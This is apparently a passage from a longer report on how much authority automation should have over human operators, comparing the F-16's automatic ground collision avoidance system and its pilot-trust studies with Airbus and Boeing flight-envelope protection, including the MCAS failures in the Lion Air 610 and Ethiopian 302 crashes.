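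AAA Foundation's *Human Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* reviewed nearly 100 articles on takeover requests and related displays, and found that most of the designs had been tested only in simulators or laboratories. The comparisons within these experiments are probably more reliable than the absolute figures. Designers can reasonably expect warnings and accurate information about limits to help on the road too, but it would be much less safe to design a real car assuming that its driver will take over in 4.1 seconds.

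## Automatic ground avoidance in fighters: a system that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and then returns control to the pilot. It exists because fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may be disoriented, overloaded or concentrating on a target, or they may have fainted because a hard turn drained blood from their heads. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force figures on the *Auto GCAS* page of Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer.

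The system entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. Like emergency braking in a car, it is on the fourth step of authority, because it acts unless the operator overrides it. The pilot can also switch it off beforehand, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. An unconscious pilot can't override the system, so it then has final authority. A conscious pilot can also add to the recovery. In one rescue that Lockheed Martin describes, a student fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre, the system rolled the jet upright, and the student came round and pulled up harder.

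### How the system predicts a crash

Auto-GCAS is rule-based. Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe how it works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. The software projects the aircraft's path over the map, works out the profile of the ground nearby, and compares the two. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, which presses the pilot into her seat with five times her weight. It returns control to her as soon as the danger has passed.

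None of these steps needs a model that has learned from data, although *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site NOWnews, describes the system as using artificial intelligence. The software needs only the aircraft's position and motion, the shape of the ground and an accurate prediction of how the jet will climb. It doesn't have to work out whether the pilot has fainted or is looking at the wrong thing.

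### Why preventing the crash ranks third

The designers required Auto-GCAS, in order of priority, to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, not to impede the mission, and to avoid hitting the ground. Ranking ground avoidance last makes sense, even for a safety system, because pilots can switch it off.

Suppose a version of the system that intervenes readily could prevent 98 of every 100 crashes, and one that intervenes less readily could prevent 90. If the first version annoyed pilots so much that they switched it off for a fifth of their flying, it would prevent only about 78. It could prevent even fewer, because pilots would be most likely to switch it off for low flying, when the risk of hitting the ground is greatest. Needless activations could also be dangerous, for example if a jet pulled up sharply into another one flying just above it.

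When the requirements conflict, their order affects what the designers do. If the software could prevent a few more crashes only by interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose, it should not try to prevent them.

### The last second and a half

To apply the second requirement, the designers had to find out when pilots would consider a recovery too early. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped identify the runs where they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Niedober and colleagues report that a single limit fitted the results well. Pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

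Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height, which works badly because a steep dive needs far more room than a shallow one. The table gives approximate heights above flat ground for a jet flying at 250 metres per second (about 560 mph), assuming its wings are already level and it pulls up at 5g without changing speed.

| Dive angle | Last height at which a 5g pull-up works | Greatest height at which pilots would accept a recovery | Height at which a warning would have to sound |
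|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 89 m | 111 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 397 m | 460 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 1,075 m | 1,183 m |

A system that always acted at 300 metres would interrupt the pilot in the shallow dive more than six seconds before she had to pull up, and would act too late to save the pilot in the steep dive.

The last column allows for the pilot's reaction. Earlier research found that even a pilot who is aware of her situation needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A warning therefore has to sound at least half a second before the earliest moment pilots accept, or some of them will hit the ground. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance alerts, and that the designers had to automate the recovery to remove the reaction time. A warning could sound late enough to avoid nuisance alerts, but it would save few people. In this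 case, giving the system more authority made it less intrusive.

Waiting also makes each activation more likely to be needed. Many pilots who are diving towards the ground five seconds before the last moment to recover are doing so deliberately and will pull up in time. With one second left, nearly all of them have started to pull up, and any who have not are probably unaware of the danger or unable to respond. Pilots have little reason to object to a recovery that begins later than their own would have.

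The disadvantage is that the system has very little room for error. The map may be slightly wrong, the sensors may give the wrong position, or the jet may climb more slowly than the software predicts. The designers had to allow for these errors within the same 1.5 seconds, during which the jet loses about 190 metres of height in the 30-degree dive. A system that acted three seconds ahead could tolerate larger errors and prevent more crashes, but it would also take the controls from pilots flying low deliberately.

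Sources differ on when the system acts. Niedober and colleagues treat 1.5 seconds as the earliest acceptable moment. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues describe 1.5 seconds as the moment of activation. Lockheed Martin says only that the recovery comes at the last instant.

### What warnings had failed to do

Before Auto-GCAS, terrain warning systems alerted pilots to the danger and indicated how to avoid it. Niedober and colleagues credit these systems with greatly reducing accidents in aviation generally, but note that nuisance warnings led pilots to turn the systems off. The warnings also could not help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot might respond to a correct warning by rolling the wrong way.

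Fighter pilots had used ground-collision warnings for years, but the warnings seem to have achieved little. After the US defence secretary ordered the armed services in 2003 to halve their accidents, a safety council at the Department of Defense found that the rate of crashes into the ground had not changed despite the addition of numerous warning systems. It concluded that only Auto-GCAS would let fighters meet the target. However, the council was making a business case for Auto-GCAS, and the warnings might have helped even though the rate was unchanged, if pilots were flying riskier missions.

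Many pilots resisted the automatic alternative. Development began in 1984, and the system took 30 years to reach ordinary squadrons. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) reproduces slides, cleared for release by the US Air Force in 2017, which say that the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community". Some of the delay was due to funding, since combat equipment often takes priority over safety equipment. Koltai and colleagues also heard that some people in the Air Force believed such crashes weeded out weak pilots, so a good pilot would not need the system. Supporters responded by promoting the system as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety.

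### What engineers and test pilots thought

The first trust studies took place shortly before the system entered service and covered people who had helped build or test it. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them. Koltai and colleagues gave an online questionnaire to 15 experimental test pilots, all of whom had flown with Auto-GCAS at least once, and interviewed them. The researchers also watched test missions and went to pilots' conferences and social events. Lyons and colleagues drew on the same project to describe what had influenced 15 test pilots' trust.

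The engineers and pilots each chose the highest level of automation they would accept for Auto-GCAS on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale. Eighty per cent of the engineers and 64 per cent of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human. The pilots with the least experience of the system chose the lowest levels. Experience may have made the others more willing to accept automation, or pilots who disliked the system may have spent less time working on it.

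Eleven pilots also marked their trust on a graph against the system's capability, once for how they remembered it at the beginning and once for the present. They tended to start with too little trust and end slightly below the diagonal line that represented perfect calibration. They called the remaining gap healthy scepticism, which their training encourages. The graph is weak evidence of calibration, however, because a pilot who overestimated the system's capability could also trust it too much and still put her mark on the line.

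According to Lyons and colleagues, the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues in interviews that it did not act sooner than they would have. They had also seen it work reliably in tests. The manoeuvre was familiar too, since pilots learn to recover from a dive by levelling the wings and pulling up hard. A pilot who recognises what the aircraft is doing is less likely to think that something has gone wrong. This may be an advantage over the crossing climbs that airliner autopilots fly in response to TCAS, which at first seem to take the aircraft towards the danger.

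Pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS more, even before flying it, because they respected the engineers and managers behind it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot introduced it. Rumours reduced trust in Auto-GCAS. Some pilots had heard that it had failed to prevent crashes, although none of the aircraft that crashed had the system, and others believed they had flown it when they had flown a different one.

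Many of the pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but did not mention that it might save them too. One said that pilots do not take off expecting to crash. This confidence could lead a pilot to switch the system off, but it might also make the system easier to accept, because a pilot who never expects it to activate has little reason to worry about it doing so.

Koltai and colleagues warn that their choice of participants may have biased the results in the system's favour. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that had developed the system, including NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. In Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons contrasts Auto-GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that used to appear on computer screens, which annoyed people because its behaviour did not match their aims. The contrast fits what the test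 pilots said, but pilots who had not worked on the system could be harder to please.

### What pilots in ordinary squadrons thought

A survey published in 2016 asked 142 operational fighter pilots online about themselves and their attitudes to the system. Their trust was related to their personal characteristics, what they had learned about the system and their circumstances, much as in Hoff and Bashir's three layers. Only about 12 per cent had experienced an activation, so most of their opinions came from training, other pilots and flights on which the system did not activate.

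*Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019) analysed a survey of 142 F-16 pilots and found that those who considered Auto-GCAS useful were much more likely to report using it. Pilots' views of how easy it was to use were moderately correlated with their views of how useful it was. Both findings are correlations between questionnaire answers, and "using" Auto-GCAS mainly means leaving it on.

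Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a plan to follow operational pilots for four years. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results. In semi-structured interviews, the researchers asked F-16 pilots how their opinions of the system had developed, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had changed their flying. The pilots generally liked the system, and the researchers judged that the pilots trusted it appropriately.

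One reason was its record of saving lives. A rescue is unusually persuasive because the aircraft records it. Lockheed Martin has published the head-up display video from the unconscious student's jet, so pilots can watch the ground approach and the jet pull away. A clinician who acts on a sepsis alert, by contrast, cannot see what would have happened without it.

Pilots also tended to blame faults on the hardware. This can protect their trust in the software, and it is reasonable if a sensor has failed and a mechanic can replace it. But the software needs working hardware to recover the aircraft, so a pilot who trusts the algorithm should not necessarily trust the system on a given flight.

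Pilots reported that activations did not harm a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. The finding matters because some people in the profession regarded these crashes as a test of skill, and a pilot who feared that a rescue would embarrass her would have a reason to switch the system off.

Training can give pilots some of the experience that real activations are too rare to provide. Some F-16s have a related function that recovers the aircraft when the pilot presses a button. Jedick's *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, a flight surgeon's account, describes a demonstration that began at about 20,000 feet. The pilot rolled upside down, entered a 30-degree dive and pressed the button, and the computer immediately took over. A pilot who has felt such a recovery at a safe height should be less startled by one near the ground. Lyons and colleagues found that experiencing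 the system in action was a key source of the test pilots' trust.

### The cue that might change how pilots fly

The Auto-GCAS display lets pilots anticipate an automatic recovery. When the software detects a possible collision, two arrowheads called chevrons appear at the sides of the head-up display and move towards each other. The system pulls up when they meet. A pilot who sees them closing can make her own recovery first and keep control without using the override.

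The chevrons also show the pilot how much room she has left. Test pilots disagreed about whether they should be on by default. Those who helped develop the system typically wanted them off, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on. The critics worried that pilots would use the chevrons as a gauge for flying closer to the ground. Three of the 15 pilots in Koltai and colleagues' study said that having Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably because of it. Ho and colleagues also found that the chevrons could change how pilots in operational squadrons fly.

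Bolder flying would cancel the system's benefit only if it were much more dangerous. Auto-GCAS's designers say it prevents 98 per cent of the crashes that would otherwise happen. If so, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many emergencies for as many of them to die as without the system. At 80 per cent, it would take only five times as many. This calculation overstates the safety margin if pilots take their extra risks where the system is weakest, such as when a sensor is faulty or a map is inaccurate. Flying lower can also have military advantages, so a commander might accept some extra risk.

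Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly. Koltai and colleagues proposed showing the chevrons to only some pilots in a simulator experiment and comparing how low the two groups flew.

### Saves and losses

On an undated page, Lockheed Martin credits Auto-GCAS with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. One passage refers to June 2019 as the future, so the number may now be higher. The count has grown from four confirmed saves in 2017, according to Air Force slides. In May 2020, Lockheed Martin said the system had saved 10 pilots and 9 aircraft, according to Defence Blog.

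Most activations are probably not saves. About 17 of the 142 pilots in the 2016 survey (12 per cent) had experienced an activation, but the whole Air Force had confirmed only four saves by the following May. Some of the other activations may have been demonstrations, some may have come just before the pilot would have pulled up anyway, and others may have been needless. The designers therefore may not have achieved their aim of a system without nuisance activations in service, although the pilots' generally favourable opinions suggest that any needless activations were not a serious burden.

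There is also no confirmed public list of aircraft that hit the ground with Auto-GCAS fitted and working, so the published count cannot be compared with a count of failures. The 98 per cent figure comes from the designers' analysis of past accidents and from tests, so it does not show what share of real emergencies the system has resolved since 2014.

*Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports that investigators traced the loss of one US F-16C to a partial power failure. That crash would count against Auto-GCAS only if the system had been on, had still had the power and data it needed, and could have flown the aircraft clear. A list of losses used to judge the system would have to separate crashes that meet these conditions from those that don't.

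Taiwan's accidents mostly involve aircraft without Auto-GCAS. NOWnews reports that Taiwan lost F-16s in 2020 and 2022 after their pilots fainted under high g-forces. In December 2025, another pilot fainted, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a fellow pilot's radio calls woke him. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which make Auto-GCAS difficult to install.

In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared over the sea at night, and Taiwan's air force urged the United States to speed up installation of Auto-GCAS. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto-GCAS could not have worked because it takes data from the same computer. If he is right, one fault can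 remove the pilot's flight data and disable Auto-GCAS at the same time, and pilots who think of it as a backup for their instruments would be trusting it too much.

Other forces are still adopting the system. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says it reached the F-35 in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two of its jet types, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports an order for Israeli F-16s. These decisions show that military buyers have confidence in the system, but not whether the pilots who will fly with it trust it.

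### Whether high authority can coexist with high trust

Most pilots studied seem to trust Auto-GCAS, even though they value their independence and it takes the controls from them. This contradicts the simple idea that people distrust a system in proportion to its authority, but several features of the case make trust easier than it would be elsewhere.

A needless recovery usually takes a few seconds and may cause a missed target, but without a necessary one the pilot would probably die. By the response rule for alarms, a pilot should therefore accept many needless recoveries for each real one. The gas plant's operator has less reason to be patient with an automatic valve, because she has to deal with every needless shutdown and may never face a serious leak.

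The system also uses its authority rarely and briefly. Most of the pilots in the 2016 survey had never felt it take control, so they were reporting trust in a system that had not yet intervened in their flying. In the smart-home experiment described earlier, people tolerated a home that acted without asking as long as it did not act against their wishes. Auto-GCAS avoids nearly all such conflicts by waiting to act until the pilot would want to pull up.

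Interviews can also make the system look more reliable than it is, because researchers can interview only pilots who survived. If the system saved 12 pilots in 15 emergencies and the other three died, every survivor would report a success, although the system had failed a fifth of the time. This bias is limited because fighter pilots work in small communities where they hear about fatal crashes, and because most of the pilots surveyed had not been rescued and so had no such reason to favour the system. But a failure can affect the system's reputation only if other pilots know that it was on and should have worked.

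The studies also provide little evidence of what pilots do. The most useful measure would be how often they switch Auto-GCAS off, and whether they do so more often before low-level missions. If pilots praised the system in interviews but disabled it near the ground, their praise would be weak evidence of trust. None of the studies compared pilots who could override the system with pilots who could not, so they cannot establish how much the override contributes to trust.

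The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that operators can trust a system that takes control from them if it acts late, in a way they recognise and for a purpose they share, and then returns control. It would be unsafe to extend this to systems that intervene for longer or on more doubtful evidence, such as airliner flight-control software that has worked against its pilots. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, considers future fighters that would monitor the pilot's body and mental workload. He argues that if a system abruptly took over because it inferred that the pilot was overloaded, it could surprise the pilot, threaten their professional identity and make them less willing to rely on it later. But a system that always waited for lengthy confirmation would be little use if the pilot suddenly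 lost consciousness. He suggests agreeing in advance on the emergencies in which the system may act, and making that mode look different from those in which it only advises or asks for consent.

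## Flight-control protections at Airbus and Boeing: who has the final say

Software on modern airliners is designed to stop pilots from flying too slowly, banking too steeply or overloading the structure. Engineers call the range of safe speeds, angles and loads the flight envelope, and they call this kind of software envelope protection. It applies throughout a flight, whereas a fighter's automatic recovery comes only at the last moment, when pilots are willing to accept it. Airbus and Boeing therefore had to decide what should happen when a pilot asks for more than the limits allow, and they chose differently. All these systems follow rules written by engineers.

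### Hard limits and soft limits

In a modern Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends inputs to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, which applies when everything is working, the computers prevent the pilot's inputs from taking the aircraft past certain limits. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the nose rises only until the wing nears its maximum safe angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Beyond that maximum, the wing would stall and lose much of its lift. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes such limits as "hard". They are on the fifth step of authority, because the system has the final say.

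Boeing has traditionally used soft limits, which warn or resist the pilot but can be overridden. On the Boeing 777, for example, the control column becomes harder to pull as the aircraft slows towards a stall, but the pilot can overcome this resistance by pulling harder.

The case for hard limits is clearest when a pilot suddenly sees a mountain ahead. In an Airbus, she can pull the stick fully back at once, and the computers will hold the aircraft close to the steepest climb the wing can manage. With soft limits, she has to find that limit herself while frightened, and she may stall if she pulls too hard.

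The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot might reasonably overstress the wings to avoid hitting another aircraft, since she could probably land with a bent wing. Suppose pilots make 1,000 commands beyond the limits, of which 990 are mistakes and 10 are justified. Hard limits would still be the worse choice if refusing a justified command did more than 99 times as much harm as allowing a mistaken one. (The figure should be lower in practice, because a soft limit also prevents some of the mistakes.)

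An Airbus pilot can't overrule the computers in the moment, so she has to trust in advance that the limits are set correctly and the sensors are accurate. A Boeing pilot needs less trust in the software but more in her own judgement about when to override a warning. Kahn and colleagues point out that both manufacturers' aircraft are very safe, so overall safety records do not show which approach is better.

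### Bad sensor data in an Airbus

In October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising off Western Australia when it twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. Australian investigators found that one of its three air data units had been sending brief false spikes in its data, including very high angle-of-attack readings. The flight-control computers compared the units' readings and were supposed to ignore any that disagreed with the others. After a spike, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but they could accept a second spike that arrived just as this period ended.

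The computers then responded as if the aircraft were about to stall, and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, at first with no apparent effect. The crew landed safely, but more than 100 people were injured, many of them because they were not wearing seat belts. The protection had followed its rules, but because it had final authority, the captain could not immediately override a command caused by a sensor fault. A soft limit might not have helped much, because the aircraft pitched down before anyone could work out what was wrong.

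Removing an aircraft's protections when the data are bad can also be dangerous. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447, another A330, caused inconsistent speed readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers left normal law, which removed the hard limit against stalling. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues attribute the accident to human error and a confusing flurry of alerts. They also report a concern that Airbus's approach had made pilots too dependent on automation and eroded their skills.

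### What MCAS was for

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added to the 737 MAX, departed from the company's usual approach. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned casings. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, this change tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered the tendency by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabiliser so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the column.

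MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It trimmed the nose down if the angle-of-attack reading exceeded a threshold. The pilot could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

Boeing gave MCAS more authority during development. It first designed the system for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low ones. The limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. That limit applied to each activation, so repeated activations could move the stabiliser much further. After the extension, Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and still classed an unintended activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". An international review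 cited by AVweb found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated too much of the MAX's certification to Boeing and had not understood the implications of the changes to MCAS.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) lists this reliance on one sensor among the nine factors Indonesian investigators identified in the first accident.

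On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column cut off electric trim that was pushing the nose down. MCAS bypassed that cut-off because it was meant to work while a pilot was pulling. Under Boeing's philosophy, a firm pull was the natural way for a pilot to override the system, but it no longer stopped the stabiliser. Pilots could still use the trim switches, or disconnect the trim motor with a pair of cut-out switches. MCAS was therefore nominally on the fourth step of authority, where a system acts unless the pilot overrides it.

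Before the first accident, the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. Kahn and colleagues suggest this omission may have broken Boeing's principle of designing around pilots' past training and experience.

### Lion Air 610

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated during take-off. The captain's speed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's, and the first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude.

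Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps for nearly two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew countered each activation until the last few, which they corrected only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

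A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They also countered several activations, but then the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used the cut-out switches. When he switched the trim motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. Afterwards the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the automatic trimming, which would have been the most useful information for the next crew.

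KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report, examines the crew's training and workload, the airline's maintenance and the certification of MCAS. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* (2019) says that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. It also quotes an investigator who thought the accident might not have happened if any one of nine problems had been absent.

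### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the first accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and instructed pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes moving the switches to cut-out and leaving them there. According to a later NTSB statement, Boeing had given every MAX operator information about MCAS four months before the second accident. But the French investigator, BEA, notes in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* that the airline distributed the information only through an electronic document system, which could not confirm that pilots had read and understood it.

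Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Ethiopia's official report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), records that the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off, while the right one read about 15. NTSB and BEA think a bird had probably broken off the left sensor's vane. The captain's stick shaker started and continued almost until the end of the flight. He tried three times to engage the autopilot, and on the third attempt it stayed on for 32 seconds.

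MCAS became active when the autopilot disconnected and the flaps finished retracting. The table shows how MCAS and the pilots moved the stabiliser. The stabiliser had been at 5.6 units for take-off, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Seconds after MCAS first acted | What happened | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | MCAS trimmed nose-down from 4.6 units | 2.1 |
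| 14 to 16 | The captain trimmed nose-up | 2.3 |
| 22 to 37 | MCAS trimmed nose-down again, and the captain reversed it | 2.3 |
| About 38 | The crew moved the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 43 | MCAS sent another command, which had no effect | 2.3 |
| About 191 | The crew had restored electric trim and used it briefly | 2.3 |
| 201 to 206 | MCAS trimmed nose-down | 1.0 |

The cut-out switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The captain had by then reversed only the second MCAS activation, so the stabiliser was stuck 2.3 units further nose-down than before MCAS first acted. The earlier Lion Air crew had used their electric trim to counter several activations before using the switches.

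To hold the nose up, the Ethiopian pilots now had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kg) for two and a half minutes. The first officer also tried the manual trim wheel, but reported that it was not working. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft had passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. BEA concludes that the excessive speed and the uncorrected trim together made the forces on both the column and the wheel unmanageable. Air load on a surface grows with the square of the speed, so at 367 knots it was about 2.4 times what it would have been at the 238 knots the crew had selected.

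The captain said that the pitch was "not enough" and then "Put them up", probably referring to the switches. Restoring electric trim gave the crew a way to raise the nose, but it also reconnected MCAS. The crew made only two short trim inputs, and five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down for the last time. The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later, killing all 157 people on board.

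EAIB names only MCAS in its probable cause. BEA agrees about MCAS's role but thinks the crew's actions also contributed, particularly before MCAS activated. The crew did not follow the procedures for a stall warning or for unreliable airspeed, and they never reduced thrust. The first officer had only about 300 flying hours and seemed overwhelmed. NTSB also wanted more analysis of the crew's performance. EAIB left NTSB's comments out of the final report, so NTSB (2022) published them separately.

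These accounts are compatible. Better flying might have saved the aircraft, but the design's safety depended on pilots responding well to a fault that was unusually hard to understand.

### The assumption of a prompt response

Boeing classed the hazard as "major" partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. The NTSB lists four of Boeing's assumptions. They were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

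| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls | Neither accident crew started the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first activation |
| Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew pulled with an average of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes |
| Pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force | The Ethiopian captain trimmed for only two seconds after the first activation |
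| Pilots would follow the procedure they had memorised | The crew of Lion Air 610 did not use the cut-out switches, and the Ethiopian crew did so after 38 seconds with the automatic throttle still engaged |

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that would cause it to move. The pilots in those tests saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column become heavy, but did not have to deal with the stick shaker or conflicting speed and altitude readings. In a real sensor failure, those alerts came first and lasted throughout the flight.

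Some of the alerts also contradicted each other. For more than two minutes, the Ethiopian captain's stick shaker warned that the aircraft was close to a stall, while a clacker warned that it was flying too fast. Whether a pilot would want to speed up or slow down depended on which warning they trusted. The clacker was right, but the crew had little time to find that out by comparing the instruments. BEA thinks they probably never saw the messages saying that the speeds and altitudes disagreed.

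The assumption had some basis. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight worked out what to do, although only after several activations. BEA reports that pilots who flew sessions in Boeing's engineering simulator felt it was instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed. But those sessions took place after the accident, so the pilots probably knew what was wrong with the aircraft. Boeing needed to know how ordinary crews would respond without that knowledge. HeraldNet's *Safety board* reports a suggestion that such tests should include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

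### Nominal and usable overrides

An override is nominal if the design provides it, and usable if the operator can carry it out under the conditions that call for it. MCAS had several nominal overrides, but each had a serious weakness.

The trim switches worked well against a single activation, but using them also allowed MCAS to act again five seconds later. A tired crew that had a 98 per cent chance of fully countering each activation would have only about a 67 per cent chance of countering 20 in a row. The cut-out switches stopped the activations permanently, but a crew that used them too early lost the fastest way of correcting the trim. They could then use the manual wheel, but only if the aircraft was slow enough for them to turn it.

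A crew therefore had to restore the trim electrically before cutting off the motor, while keeping the speed down. They also had to recognise that the stabiliser was the main problem while other alerts suggested a stall or faulty instruments. By the time the Ethiopian first officer tried the manual trim wheel, MCAS was disconnected, but the stabiliser was still close to where MCAS's first activation had left it. In practice MCAS had come close to having final authority, although Boeing had not designed it to.

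Counting the controls that can stop a system is therefore a poor way to judge its authority. A better test would simulate the underlying fault with all the alerts it causes, and measure how many ordinary crews regain control in time. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the effect of all the possible alerts when they assume that pilots will respond immediately. It also recommended displays that show crews more clearly which action matters most.

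### The changes to MCAS

In an October 2019 statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing restated the main software changes it had announced that March. MCAS would act only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. The pilot could always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also said it was updating crew manuals and training. US regulators let the MAX return to service in November 2020 and required its pilots to complete new simulator training.

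Comparing the sensors makes a false activation much less likely. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. MCAS would activate falsely about that often with a single sensor, but only once in 10 billion flights if it compared two sensors that failed independently. But it would also be unavailable on about two flights in 100,000, because the software can detect that the sensors disagree but not which one is right. The benefit would be smaller if one cause, such as a maintenance error, affected both sensors. The Qantas accident showed that even software that compares three sources can let a false reading through.

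The other changes matter if the comparison fails. The system can activate only once, so the crew has to counter it only once, and its effect is limited, so pilots can again override it by pulling on the column. This restores Boeing's traditional philosophy, in which the pilot can overrule the automation with a natural movement. Disclosure and training should help pilots recognise a fault, but the Ethiopian accident suggests that written information is a weak safeguard on its own.

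### What the accidents say about pilots' trust

The MAX accidents, which Kahn and colleagues use in a discussion of automation bias, are poor examples of pilots following MCAS uncritically. The Lion Air crews could neither trust nor distrust a function that nobody had explained to them, and all three crews fought its commands. The Ethiopian captain's repeated attempts to engage the autopilot, including one about half a minute before the crash, are better evidence of reliance on automation, though he may have been overloaded and seeking help rather than trusting it too much.

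The accidents also gave pilots a reason to trust Boeing less, because the company had changed how the aircraft behaved without properly telling them. Fighter pilots, by contrast, trusted automatic ground avoidance partly because they respected the people who built it. The accident reports cover crew performance and aircraft certification, so they do not measure how much other pilots trusted the MAX afterwards. The aircraft's return to service is not a good measure either, since airline pilots generally fly the type their employer assigns them. Researchers could study this trust by asking MAX pilots what they think MCAS can do, then testing in a simulator whether they override it when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

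### What carries over to learned systems

On Flight 302, MCAS exactly followed a short programmed rule, using a false measurement. A controller trained on data could fail in the same way if it depended on one sensor, so its designers would have the same reasons to compare sources, limit each action and test whether pilots can use the override. Pilots facing contradictory alarms would probably find a learned system's mistakes at least as hard to diagnose as those of MCAS.

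A learned system could be harder to repair than MCAS. Once investigators had identified the faulty reading, engineers could trace each MCAS command to a rule and change that rule. A learned controller might make a mistake in an unfamiliar situation even when all its sensors are accurate, and there may be no single rule to correct. The MAX accidents don't show how often this would happen or whether a learned system would have done worse. One trained on normal flights might have flagged the reading's jump to 74.5 degrees in under a second as implausible, though a simple rule could have done the same.

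## Control rooms that let software act: railway signalling and process plants

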